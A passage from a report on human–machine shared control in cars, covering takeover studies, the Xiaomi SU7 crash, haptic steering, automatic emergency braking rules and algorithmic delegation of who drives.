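Gruden and colleagues argue that the time budget should cover both the takeover time and the stabilisation time. An average takeover time of 2.7 seconds plus eight seconds for steering to stabilise comes to nearly 11 seconds, slightly more than the ten that the UN rules guarantee. With the Leeds figures, the total is about 40 seconds. Their standard is more reasonable for a driver who has to change lanes at speed than for one who only has to stop in her lane, since she can brake in a straight line without perfect steering.

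### Crash rates in 36 simulator papers

Most researchers have measured how fast drivers respond, but not whether they crash. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviews 36 simulator papers published between 2015 and 2020. All 36 include takeover times, but only nine include times to collision and only eight include crash rates. Four of those eight recorded no crashes. In the other four, the crash rate ranged from 0 to 60%, depending on how much time drivers had to take over, what they were doing and where they were looking.

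A small experiment without crashes is weak evidence of safety. If 31 people, about the average sample in the review, all avoid the obstacle, the true crash rate could still be as high as 9% (at 95% confidence).

Soares and colleagues extracted 150 average takeover times from the papers, and 22 of these times had a matching crash rate. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the results into four groups, each with similar test conditions.

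| Typical conditions in the group | Mean takeover time | Mean crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced simulator, usually with a compulsory distracting task | 2.54 s | 15.4% (10 results) |
| Advanced simulator, more often without a distracting task | 2.64 s | 1.7% (8 results) |
| Basic simulator, usually without a takeover request and often without a task | 1.55 s | 0% (4 results) |
| Mid-range simulator, long time budget | 3.18 s | No data |

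The first two groups took over equally fast, but one crashed nine times as often, a difference that takeover times alone would have missed. However, the crash rates come from very few results, and the groups differ in several ways, so distraction may not explain the whole gap.

### Distraction, drowsiness and traffic

Comparisons within a single experiment give better evidence on distraction. Zeeb and colleagues, whose work Soares and colleagues review, sorted drivers into risk groups by how much they looked at the road and how they moved their eyes. High-risk drivers crashed in 45.0% of cases and low-risk drivers in 15.2%. People who seldom look at the road may also be worse drivers in other ways, so gaze probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But in three other experiments, drivers crashed more often as the researchers made the distracting task harder.

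Choi and colleagues found that a mentally demanding task delayed the lane change drivers needed to make, while a visual task made their steering more erratic after the danger had passed. A researcher who stopped recording at the lane change would have missed the second effect.

A driver with nothing to do may become drowsy. After long automated stretches, drivers in a study by Bourrelly and colleagues reacted later and swerved more sharply. Feldhütter and colleagues found no difference in takeover performance between 5 and 20 minutes of automated driving, although drivers' eyes responded more slowly after 20. Twenty minutes is short for a motorway journey, and resting may have made some of these drivers more alert.

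Secondary tasks can therefore help as well as harm. Wu and colleagues found that such tasks kept younger drivers more alert without worsening their takeovers. Older drivers became just as drowsy with a task as without one, and they took over less well when they had a task. If that holds on the road, a ban on all secondary tasks would help older drivers but could make younger ones sleepier.

Traffic makes the takeover harder because the driver has to find a gap as well as avoid the hazard. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, drivers took longer to feel stable when several vehicles were nearby, or when a crash had happened ahead of them rather than in the oncoming lane. In earlier work by Merat and colleagues, people in automated cars looked at the road more when traffic was heavy. In another of their experiments, drivers busy with other tasks performed worse when they had to change lanes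 around an incident.

Louw and colleagues found worse takeovers in fog, while Vogelpohl and colleagues found quicker reactions in rain. Both could be true, since a driver who reacts quickly may still manoeuvre badly.

### Do simulator results hold on real roads?

Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so participants may take risks that they would avoid on a motorway. But they also know that something is likely to happen, which makes them more alert than an owner on a routine commute. These effects bias the results in opposite directions, and it is unclear which is larger.

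The equipment matters too. Of the 36 papers that Soares and colleagues reviewed, 17 used simulators that move, 11 used a car or a mock-up surrounded by projected images, and five used little more than a gaming wheel, pedals and ordinary monitors. Even in an advanced simulator, drivers may underestimate their speed. Gruden and colleagues defend simulators by citing studies that found results comparable with real cars, but their examples concern vehicle dynamics and car sickness, and don't show that people would take over in a simulator as they would in a real car.

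Simulators show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. If distracted drivers crash more often than attentive ones in a simulator, they probably do so on the road too. It is much riskier to assume that 15% of distracted owners would crash, or that steering settles after exactly eight seconds.

In the Californian road tests mentioned earlier, test drivers took over quickly, but their takeover times do not show how well they drove afterwards.

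Test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues showed that drivers in real cars also fail to respond properly to real obstacles. But those drivers were supervising partial automation and received no takeover request, so their crash rate is a poor estimate for Level 3.

### What helps drivers take over safely?

Earlier notice is the best-supported way to help people drive safely after taking over. Soares and colleagues report that Wan and Wu found the probability of a crash fell to almost zero when drivers had more than ten seconds' notice. Wan and Wu used a basic simulator, so the threshold may be different on the road. Sanghavi and colleagues found that drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven. In a study by Tan and Zhang, drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds' notice.

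Remedies that only make drivers react faster are less promising. Kraut and colleagues found that assertively worded takeover requests shortened reaction times but had no other effect on driving or stress. Some of the displays Gold and colleagues tested led to quicker reactions but worse manoeuvres.

Merat and colleagues' second drive in effect tested another remedy, a system that switches itself off when the driver stops watching the road. By the third time it switched off, about half the drivers had learned to keep their eyes on the road. Until they learn, though, the system hands control to inattentive people. Handing over at regular intervals avoids this, but Merat and colleagues concede that it isn't very practical, since few people would buy a system that makes them drive every six minutes.

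Several researchers recommend asking drivers to take over in stages, with an early notice to look up and a later one to take the wheel. Gruden and colleagues used a version of this near a simulated school, where a countdown appeared five seconds before the alarm, doubling the notice to ten seconds. They analysed these takeovers together with the others, so their results don't show whether the extra stage helped.

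Displays can also show drivers what to do. When Wu and colleagues included a recommended steering direction in the takeover request, drivers reacted faster and with less mental effort. But the recommendation could be wrong if the system misinterprets the scene, and difficulty interpreting the scene may be why it requested the takeover. At the spilled load, a car that treats the solid line as a boundary might direct the commuter away from the hard shoulder, even though the officer is signalling to use it.

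The car could also keep helping after the driver takes the wheel. Gruden and colleagues list steering wheels that guide the driver's hands and systems that brake gradually among recent designs, but they don't report how much either helps. If the pattern from Leeds is typical, drivers would need steering support most between about 10 and 25 seconds after the takeover, when they overcorrect. A system that switched off at the driver's first touch would provide no support during that period.

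Gruden and colleagues cite two research groups, Butmee and colleagues and Pipkorn and colleagues, who found that in certain situations drivers could hardly ever regain stable control after taking over. Both groups recommend that the car stop by itself in those situations instead of asking the driver to take over.

### The Xiaomi crash: two to four seconds

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, eastern China, killing all three occupants. The car was using Xiaomi's highway assistance, a partial automation system that the driver was supposed to supervise. Barriers diverted traffic onto the opposite side of the road because of roadworks.

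Xiaomi published preliminary data from the car three days later, which Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, reproduces:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Highway assistance switched on; speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Alert for an obstacle ahead; car begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes control, turns the wheel 22 degrees left and presses the brake pedal 31% |
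| 22:44:26 | Wheel 1 degree to the right; brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

The driver acted about one second after the alert, much faster than the average in simulator experiments. But she pressed the brake pedal only about half as far as hard braking typically requires, according to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*. An engineer told the outlet that turning the wheel as far as she did at that speed could easily cause a skid. The car almost cleared the barrier but struck it with the front passenger side.

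Braking harder might not have prevented the crash. The impact came two to four seconds after the alert, during which the car covered roughly 60 to 120 metres. If the driver had braked at 7 metres per second squared, starting one second after the alert, the car would have stopped within 120 metres, but with only 60 metres it would still have hit the barrier at about 90 km/h.

If the car had braked that hard by itself at the moment of the alert, it would have hit the barrier at no more than about 50 km/h. The same model had earned the top rating in a Chinese insurers' test that simulated a similar collision at 64 km/h, and the dummies were unharmed. The three people who died might therefore have survived if the car had braked hard during the second in which it slowed gently and the driver worked out what to do. But Xiaomi had not designed the car's emergency braking to respond to barriers,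 partly because doing so can cause false braking, according to TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025).

TechNode also cites Chinese guidelines that suggest at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver's takeover. To give that much warning at 116 km/h, the car would have to detect the barrier more than 320 metres away. The SU7 involved had cameras and radar but no lidar, and an industry insider told KrASIA that camera-based systems of this type become much less reliable beyond about 60 metres. At 116 km/h, a car covers 60 metres in less than two seconds. Only a lower speed or advance information about the roadworks could have given the driver enough time.

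In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s because their highway assistance might not recognise or respond properly to extreme situations, according to OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025). The remedy was a software update.

A driver who takes the wheel a second or two before impact is in control when the car crashes, even if the automated system created the danger. The journalist 刘 (2026) reported in *临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台* that, a year after the recall, China's Supreme People's Court told judges to uphold claims against both the driver and the carmaker when a vehicle defect and a driver's mistake together cause harm. Courts can also order carmakers to provide complete records of what the system did, so a case doesn't have to rely on the data a company chooses to publish.

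## Can both drive at once, or the machine step in only when needed?

In two kinds of design, the person drives throughout, so a moving car is never handed to someone who has not been driving. Under shared control in the narrow sense, the person and the machine act on the controls together. Under a guardian design, the machine intervenes only to prevent a crash. Automatic emergency braking, the simplest guardian, roughly halves how often a car runs into the back of another. Continuous steering support has done well in simulators, but there is little evidence that it prevents many crashes on real roads.

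### A steering wheel that pulls

In haptic shared control, the driver feels the machine's steering through her hands. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, describe it as an arrangement in which both parties push on the same control, and the position of that control directs the car. A common version works like a spring. The machine calculates a target angle for the steering wheel and pulls the wheel towards it:

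T = k_m·(θ_m − θ)

Here T is the machine's torque, θ_m is its target angle, θ is the wheel's actual angle and k_m is the stiffness of the spring. If the target is 10 degrees to the left, the wheel is 4 degrees to the left and the stiffness is 0.5 newton metres per degree, the driver feels a pull of 3 newton metres to the left. She can follow it, ignore it or resist it.

The stiffness determines how much authority the machine has. At zero the person drives alone, and at a very high value the machine drives because the person can't turn the wheel away from the target. Abbink and colleagues want the force to stay low enough for a person to overcome. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020), a simulator experiment with 15 men, capped the torque at 5 newton metres for this reason. On an ordinary steering wheel, that is like a weight of about 2.7 kilograms hanging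 from the rim.

Pedals can work in a similar way. The Delft researchers built an accelerator that becomes harder to press as the car ahead gets closer. In the fog, the commuter would feel the pedal push back before she could see the truck, but she would still have to brake herself.

### What drivers gain in simulators

In a 2005 experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie, which Abbink and colleagues review, a spring of this kind improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the need to look at the road by about 29%. The Delft group's system predicted the car's position 0.7 seconds ahead and pulled harder as the car approached the edge of the lane. Drivers kept to their lane better and steered less, but some sometimes resisted the pull because they preferred a different line through the bend.

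One way to reduce such conflicts is to adjust the machine's strength to the driver. If she grips the wheel tightly, she could be disagreeing with the machine's steering, in which case it should pull less, or struggling, in which case it should pull more. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) compared both rules, using forearm sensors to measure grip. In *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021), 18 people made double lane changes in a simulator. Whether or not they were distracted, support that adapted to their forearm muscle activity gave them less work and a lower risk of leaving the lane than fixed support or none.

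These experiments are short and involve few people. Abbink and colleagues also point out that researchers usually compare haptic support with manual driving, not with full automation, and assume that the machine's target is always right.

### When the average hits the obstacle

A driver's arms also act like a spring, since they hold the wheel near the angle she wants and she can stiffen them by tensing her muscles. Call her stiffness k_h and her desired angle θ_h. If we leave out the resistance of the tyres, the wheel settles where the two pulls cancel:

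θ = (k_h·θ_h + k_m·θ_m) / (k_h + k_m)

This is the blending rule from the start of the report, u = λ·u_h + (1 − λ)·u_c, with λ = k_h / (k_h + k_m). The driver can raise her share, λ, by tensing her arms. If software mixes the two commands instead, she can't feel the machine's share, and Abbink and colleagues expect her to have trouble knowing when and how to disagree with it.

Blending has a serious flaw, which is that the average of two good plans can be a bad one. Suppose a truck has stalled in the middle lane of a motorway and the lanes on both sides are free. The driver steers to move 3 metres left, and the machine steers to move 3 metres right. If the car's sideways movement is proportional to the blended command, then:

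movement to the left = 3·(2λ − 1) metres

The truck is 2.5 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres, so the car must move at least 2.15 metres sideways to miss it. If the driver and the machine have equal authority, the car goes straight into the truck. If the driver has 80% of the authority, the car moves only 1.8 metres and clips the truck. The car misses only if one of them has more than 86% of the authority and is almost driving alone.

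Averaging does little harm if both parties choose the same side and differ only about how far to go. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) distinguishes this type of conflict, a mismatch in the path, from a mismatch in the planned manoeuvre. But it tests both on a simulated driver, so it can't show how people would respond.

Griffiths and Gillespie tested drivers by putting objects in the path that the machine was following, so that they had to steer around them against its pull. Drivers hit more of the objects with the machine's support than without it, and had to work harder, even though the researchers had kept the pull weak to allow lane changes.

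Steering support that turns off when the driver signals will still resist her lane change if she forgets to signal. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama, 2015) describes a system that infers her intention from the wheel instead. It multiplies the driver's torque and its own by the car's sideways speed. If the car is moving left while the driver pushes left and the machine pulls right, her result is positive and the machine's is negative. This indicates that she is changing lanes against the machine's resistance, so it can switch its target to the new lane. In the paper's tests, this made lane changes smoother and improved lane keeping.

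Della Penna and colleagues at Delft built a system that let the driver choose which way to steer around a sudden obstacle. It weakened the spring that held the wheel straight. In very urgent cases it reversed the spring, so that the wheel pushed away from the centre towards whichever side the driver began to turn. In a simulator, drivers crashed less often with this support than without it, used less force and responded at least a tenth of a second sooner. Wang and colleagues mention another possibility, which is to combine probabilities instead of commands. A computer could then give "left" and "right" high scores and "straight on" a score near zero, and choose one side instead of averaging the two.

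At the spilled load, a machine that treats the solid line as a boundary would pull the commuter back towards the mattresses. She would feel the pull and could overpower it, but doing so would take some time and effort.

### If the support stops

Nobody has shown how well drivers cope when haptic support fails after months of use. Abbink and colleagues suggest that people who continuously feel the machine's actions would keep their skills and notice its errors more easily, but they say this is unproven. They also list overreliance and dependence on the system among the questions researchers have hardly studied.

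A rough calculation shows how quickly a driver would have to react if the machine failed on a bend. On a bend with a radius of 600 metres, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs a sideways acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared. Suppose the driver supplies a third of the steering and the machine the rest. If the machine cuts out and the driver doesn't adjust, the sideways acceleration is 1 metre per second squared too low. With 0.9 metres between its side and the lane line, the car crosses the line after about 1.3 seconds. If the machine had been steering alone, the car would cross after 1.1 seconds.

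The extra time is tiny. She benefits more from already having her hands on the wheel, where she can feel the pull disappear. But in the 2021 experiment, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the fixed support, so a distracted driver might supply much less than a third.

### Lane support on real roads

Many cars on sale have simpler systems related to haptic shared control. Lane-keeping assistance nudges the steering when the car nears a line, while lane centring steers continuously. The best field evidence comes from PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by carmakers and NHTSA of 7.7 million vehicles involved in crashes in 16 US states.

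Cars with lane warning and lane keeping had 5.3% fewer crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. Cars that also had lane centring had 4.4% fewer, which is not a meaningful difference. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 9.2% and 10.6%, respectively. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports a somewhat larger effect for General Motors vehicles, where lane keeping cut injury crashes by 14%.

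These figures understate how much the support helps when it is on, because some drivers switch it off. PARTS recorded whether a car had the feature when it left the factory, not whether it was on, and earlier research found that drivers use lane keeping less than other kinds of assistance. If only half of the drivers had it on, a 5% reduction across all the cars would mean a reduction of about 10% for those who used it.

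Continuous support may also tempt people to do other things while driving. Jessica Jermakian of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety said in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that the institute sees no safety benefit from lane centring and adaptive cruise control, and that people using them are more likely to be distracted. This is only weak evidence against haptic shared control, because drivers often use lane centring to let the car steer while they supervise, which has the problems described earlier.

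### A machine that guards the limits

The machine can also push the driver away from danger instead of pulling her towards an ideal line. In 1993, Rosenberg proposed "virtual fixtures" in robotics, which are forces that keep an operator's tool out of forbidden areas. Some acted as rigid walls, and others pushed back harder as the tool got closer. According to Abbink and colleagues, one version improved performance by up to 70%.

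Safe-envelope control applies the same principle to a car. The envelope is the set of positions, speeds and directions from which the car can still avoid a collision and stay on the road without skidding. While the driver's command keeps the car inside the envelope, the machine leaves it alone. Otherwise, the machine substitutes the safe command closest to hers:

choose the safe u that minimises (u − u_h)²

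When the only danger is a stationary obstacle ahead and the machine can only brake, the car is inside the envelope as long as the machine can still stop it in time. At 108 km/h, if the machine takes 0.3 seconds to start braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 73 metres to stop. In the fog, an ideal guardian whose radar had detected the truck would do nothing until the commuter was 73 metres away, then brake and stop the car just short of the truck. Without help, she would see the truck too late to stop.

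In a design that some engineers call "parallel autonomy", an automated driving system runs in parallel with the driver, checks her commands and acts only when it predicts a crash. Toyota's research institute calls its version Guardian. This design avoids the averaging problem. With the truck in the middle lane, both left and right are safe, so the machine doesn't intervene whichever side she chooses.

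But the envelope is only as accurate as the machine's interpretation of the scene. At the spilled load, a guardian that never let the car cross a solid line would stop the commuter from following the police officer's directions. A softer limit would let her push through, but it would also let a drunk driver do so when the machine was right. Carmakers have mostly avoided this dilemma by starting with a narrower task, braking for an obstacle directly ahead.

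### What automatic emergency braking prevents

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras, radar or both to detect a likely collision. It usually warns the driver first and brakes if she does not respond, or brakes harder if she brakes too lightly. NHTSA says almost all new light vehicles in the United States now have it as standard.

PARTS compared cars with and without the system:

| Type of crash | Reduction with AEB | 95% interval |
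|---|---|---|
| Car runs into the back of another, any severity | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| The same, with a moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| The same, with a serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |
| Car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other non-motorist, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |
| The same, with a serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5% to 17.8% |

The last two rows cover systems that can also detect people outside cars. Braking for other vehicles has improved, with the reduction in crashes rising from 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for 2021 to 2023. This braking works less well in bad weather and on poor road surfaces. The smaller effect on serious crashes may come from high speeds and impaired drivers, which PARTS notes the systems are not designed to address.

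PARTS had no mileage, so it used the number of times a car was hit from behind as a measure of how much it was driven:

reduction = 1 − (striking / struck, with AEB) / (striking / struck, without AEB)

This is an odds ratio, like the misleading one for dusk, but there is good reason to trust this one because a car's own braking system should have little effect on how often other drivers hit it. Sudden braking could have some effect, but if AEB made a car 5% more likely to be hit from behind, the true reduction would still be about 47% instead of 49%.

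The General Motors study found that AEB cut injury crashes by 57%, close to the PARTS figure. Both figures come from crashes on real roads involving ordinary owners, so they are much firmer evidence than any simulator result.

### Darkness, pedestrians and turns

Emergency braking for pedestrians works mainly when there is light. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), a release from the insurers' institute, reports that cars with it had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but that it made no difference at night on roads without streetlights. The study's abstract, reproduced in Safe Home Alabama's *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, adds that there was no evidence of a benefit where the speed limit was 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning. (PARTS's much smaller 8.5% includes cyclists and people on scooters, which may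 explain part of the gap.)

Those failures matter because more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). Drivers also see poorly in those conditions, so they most need the system's help when it works least well.

Clothing that helps people see a pedestrian can even make automatic braking less reliable. Smith (2025), in *High-Visibility Clothes Are 'Invisible' to Autobrake Systems, Says IIHS*, describes night tests of three 2023 SUVs at 25 mph, a speed from which a car can brake to a stop in about 9 metres. A Honda and a Mazda hit most of the dummies. Both slowed for a dummy in black but not for one wearing reflective strips. A Subaru avoided the dummy in every test except one with reflective clothing.

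Newer systems handle more situations. Since 2024 the institute has tested braking at 31, 37 and 43 mph. ConsumerAffairs' *These 22 vehicles are best at avoiding collisions* reports that 22 of 30 vehicles earned one of the top two ratings. The poorly rated vehicles hit a motorcycle target even at 31 mph.

Some cars now also brake for crossing traffic at intersections. In November 2026 the motoring organisation AAA published tests of four 2026 models. According to CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Intersection AEB Handles Left Turns* (2026), all four avoided every collision in a standard left-turn test, but only the Tesla Model Y avoided a car that turned into its path. The Hyundai Tucson did not respond if the driver turned left without signalling. A guardian system may therefore need to predict what the driver will do, as well as detect what is ahead.

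### Why braking at high speed is harder

A car travelling at 28 mph must start braking at least 0.9 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle if it is to avoid it by braking alone, at 7 metres per second squared. At 62 mph, it must start at least 2.0 seconds before. Swerving takes about the same time at any speed, with a 2-metre sideways move at 5 metres per second squared taking about 0.9 seconds.

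At 28 mph, the machine can wait to brake until the driver has almost no chance of steering around the obstacle. At 62 mph, it has to brake more than a second before that point to avoid a crash, when an attentive driver may be about to change lanes. If it waits until a crash is almost certain, it can only reduce the force of the impact, but if it brakes earlier, it will sometimes do so when the driver has everything under control.

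Automatic braking will also sometimes activate when nothing is in the way. Suppose a car passes 1,000 signs, bridges and parked cars a year that could look like obstacles, and the software wrongly brakes for one in 10,000. The car would then brake unnecessarily about once every ten years, nearly three times as often as the average vehicle is in a police-reported crash. Stricter conditions for braking, such as Ford's, reduce this risk but make the car more likely to fail to brake for a real obstacle.

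Truck drivers have reported false braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a bend, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. In 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints, some about trucks that stopped completely in a traffic lane. The investigation is still open. Complaints can't show how often this happens, and NHTSA is still asking the industry for data on false braking in cars and its dangers.

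### The US rule

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which makes automatic emergency braking (AEB) compulsory on new cars and light trucks and sets requirements that would be hard for most current systems to meet. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, they must also brake when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, and must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. The standard also covers false braking and malfunction detection.

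The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued in January 2025, after NHTSA rejected most of the carmakers' objections. The court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for automatic emergency braking in light vehicles from September 2029 to September 2031. Its release is headlined *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the change is not final. The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication to comment, and the 2029 date in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) applies until NHTSA adopts the change. The agency argues that the technology has developed more slowly than expected, and that 2025 models could not consistently avoid collisions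 in tests at high speed and in low light.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) opposes the extension. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the group calling it "an unnecessary delay". The group finds the extension especially confusing because the same department is speeding up the introduction of automated vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking.

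NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. If that is right, a two-year delay would lead to about 700 more deaths, or fewer if carmakers improved their systems anyway. The agency's test results are a reason to doubt that every carmaker could comply by 2029, but they also show that the systems now on sale are weakest in the conditions where many pedestrians die.

### Compared with taking turns

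| | Haptic shared control | Guardian, such as AEB | Traded control at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must do | Steer and watch the road throughout | Drive and watch the road throughout | Nothing until the car asks, then take over within seconds |
| Human errors it can correct | Drifting, and late or rough steering | Failing to brake, if the machine detects the hazard | Almost any, but only while the machine is driving |
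| Machine errors the person can correct | A wrong pull, if she notices and resists it | A missed hazard, if she sees it; false braking only once it has begun | Those that the car detects early enough to hand over |
| Who can override whom | The driver can overpower the machine | The machine can brake when the driver doesn't; in many cars she can cancel by steering or accelerating | The driver can take over at any time; the car can stop if she doesn't respond |

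A guardian's great advantage is that the driver is still driving when it fails to detect something. If AEB misses a stopped car, the driver has the same chance of avoiding it as in a car without AEB, unless she has come to rely on the system. At Level 3, an undetected failure leaves nobody in charge. Neither haptic control nor a guardian requires an algorithm to choose who drives, although a guardian does have to decide when to intervene.

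The drawback is that the commuter can't read her email and must be fit to drive, since AEB will not keep a drunk or sleeping driver in her lane. Traded control gives her free time, and it removes her errors altogether on the stretches where the machine drives well.

The designs can also work together in one car. Haptic support could steady the driver's steering after a Level 3 takeover. AEB could protect her if she took the wheel before she understood the scene, but only if it was designed to brake for the obstacle ahead. Xiaomi's AEB, for example, was not designed to brake for barriers.

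## Can an algorithm decide who should drive?

A delegation manager would continuously compare the human driver and the automated system and give control to the one likely to do less harm, even if neither has noticed a problem. By contrast, a Level 3 system hands over control only when it reaches its limits, and a guardian intervenes only when a crash is close. In one set of simulations, a delegation manager avoided every crash that a better choice of driver could have prevented. But the researchers also simulated the human driver and gave the two drivers different weaknesses.

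### The rule and an example

The manager should choose the driver d with the lowest value of

Σ P(c)·H(d, c) + S(d)

Here P(c) is the probability that the car is in condition c, H(d, c) is the expected harm from driver d in that condition, and S(d) is the harm that switching to d would add, which is zero if d is already driving.

The figures below are invented and give errors per million miles.

| Condition | Share of miles | Human | Machine |
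|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 90% | 2 | 1 |
| Fog | 5% | 20 | 5 |
| Unusual scenes | 5% | 3 | 30 |
| Average over all miles | | 2.95 | 2.65 |

If the better driver controls the car on every mile and switching adds no risk, the average falls to 1.30, less than half of what either driver achieves alone.

In this example, the manager has no reason to change drivers when fog arrives, because the machine drives better than the human both in fog and on a clear road. Switching improves on the machine alone only in unusual scenes, where the human makes 27 fewer errors per million miles. Giving her control therefore reduces errors only if the handovers add fewer than 27 errors per million miles driven in those scenes.

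How strict that limit is depends on how long each unusual scene lasts. If the scenes are ten-mile diversions, a million miles of them contain 100,000 handovers to the human and back, which may add at most one error per 3,700 round trips. If they are a tenth of a mile long, like the spilled load, there are ten million round trips, which may add at most one error per 370,000. Distracted drivers in the takeover experiments crashed far more often than that, although they were facing staged emergencies. On these figures, a manager should hand over for long roadworks but probably not for a short obstruction like the spilled load.

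### When the car misjudges the condition

Perfect switching also assumes that the manager can tell which condition the car is in. Suppose it hands over whenever a detector reports an unusual scene. The detector catches a share s of the unusual miles and raises false alarms on a share f of the others. Before any handover costs,

errors saved per million miles = 1.35·s − 1.65·f

The 1.35 is the 27 errors multiplied by the 5% of miles where they occur. The 1.65 is the harm from having the human drive every ordinary mile, and nearly half of it comes from fog.

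| Detector | Average errors per million miles | Share of handed-over miles that are really unusual | Most errors that handovers may add, per million handed-over miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.30 | 100% | 27 |
| Catches 80%, with 5% false alarms | 1.65 | 46% | 11 |
| Catches 20%, with 5% false alarms | 2.46 | 17% | 3 |

The middle detector looks good before counting the risk added by handovers, since it achieves about three quarters of the possible risk reduction. But more than half of its handovers are pointless, so each one must add much less risk for the manager to be worth using. The last detector is closer to what a car with many undetected failures would have. If the software classifies the police officer as an ordinary pedestrian with high confidence, it also assigns a low probability to the scene being unusual, so the rule leaves the machine in charge.

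A car may also hand over control in the wrong conditions, for instance by asking the human to take over in bad weather, as the UN rules for Level 3 require. With the figures above, giving the human the fog as well as the unusual scenes raises the average from 1.30 to 2.05 and loses more than half of the gain. The same request would be sensible for a car whose sensors fail in fog, so a manager needs error rates for the particular car.

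When the manager is unsure, the rule gives a threshold. Let p be the probability that a scene is unusual rather than an ordinary clear road, and let h be the errors that handovers add per million miles. Handing over pays if

27·p > (1 − p) + h

If handovers add no errors, a probability of about 4% is enough to justify one. If they add 10 errors per million miles, the manager should wait until the probability reaches 39%, which may be too late at motorway speed.

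### Fog crashes without fog miles

*Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023) cites US crash data to show that difficult conditions matter. The data include 39,690 injury crashes in fog or similar weather between 2016 and 2020, of which 18,911 also happened in darkness.

These are counts without exposure. To find out how dangerous fog is, one needs

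risk in fog relative to average = share of crashes in fog / share of miles driven in fog

The first share is roughly half a percent, if injury crashes were about as common then as in 2024. If Americans also drive half a percent of their miles in fog, driving in fog is no more dangerous than average. If they drive only a tenth of a percent of their miles in fog, it is four or five times as dangerous. Fuchs and colleagues don't report mileage, so their counts are consistent with either.

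The numbers are also less reliable than they look. They include no injury crashes in dark, foggy conditions anywhere in the United States in June or July 2019, which is hard to believe. They are probably estimates scaled up from a sample of police reports.

The researchers looked for similar data on automated cars but found none, which they attribute to company secrecy and the small number of such cars. They instead cite research on sensor problems, such as snow blocking a camera or a small sticker that stops software from recognising a stop sign. This is good evidence that both human drivers and automated systems can fail, but it does not show that either would do better where the other fails, for example that a machine would drive better than a person in fog.

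### A manager with two views of the road

In the 2023 study, the manager chooses between a simulated human and a simulated automated driving system at every time step. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, the simulator setting the paper mentions, the manager chooses ten times a second.

The manager receives two pictures of the scene, one showing what the human can see and the other showing what the machine's sensors detect. Each picture passes through its own image-processing network. The manager combines the results with numbers for the weather, the light and the distance to the goal. It then estimates how well the drive will end if the human takes the next step and how well it will end if the machine does, and picks the one with the higher estimate.

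It learns these estimates by trial and error from a single reward at the end of each drive:

R = 100 − s − d if the car reaches its goal

R = −100 − s − d if it does not

Here s is the number of time steps and d is the number of times the manager changes drivers and changes back within three consecutive steps. Fuchs and colleagues gave one reward per drive rather than one for each correct choice, so they did not have to specify which choices were correct. This means the same method could in principle work for tasks other than driving.

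The reward penalizes quick reversals very lightly. At one of the simulated junctions, a successful drive scores about −67 and a crash about −184, so preventing one crash outweighs the penalty for well over a hundred reversals.

A manager in a real car would also struggle to know what the human sees. The researchers generate the human's view in the simulation, but software in a car would have to infer it from the weather and the direction of the driver's eyes. Ford's driver monitor shows how that can go wrong. Fuchs and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by adding random errors to the manager's estimates of fog and darkness, and the manager still made the right choices.

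### No avoidable crashes

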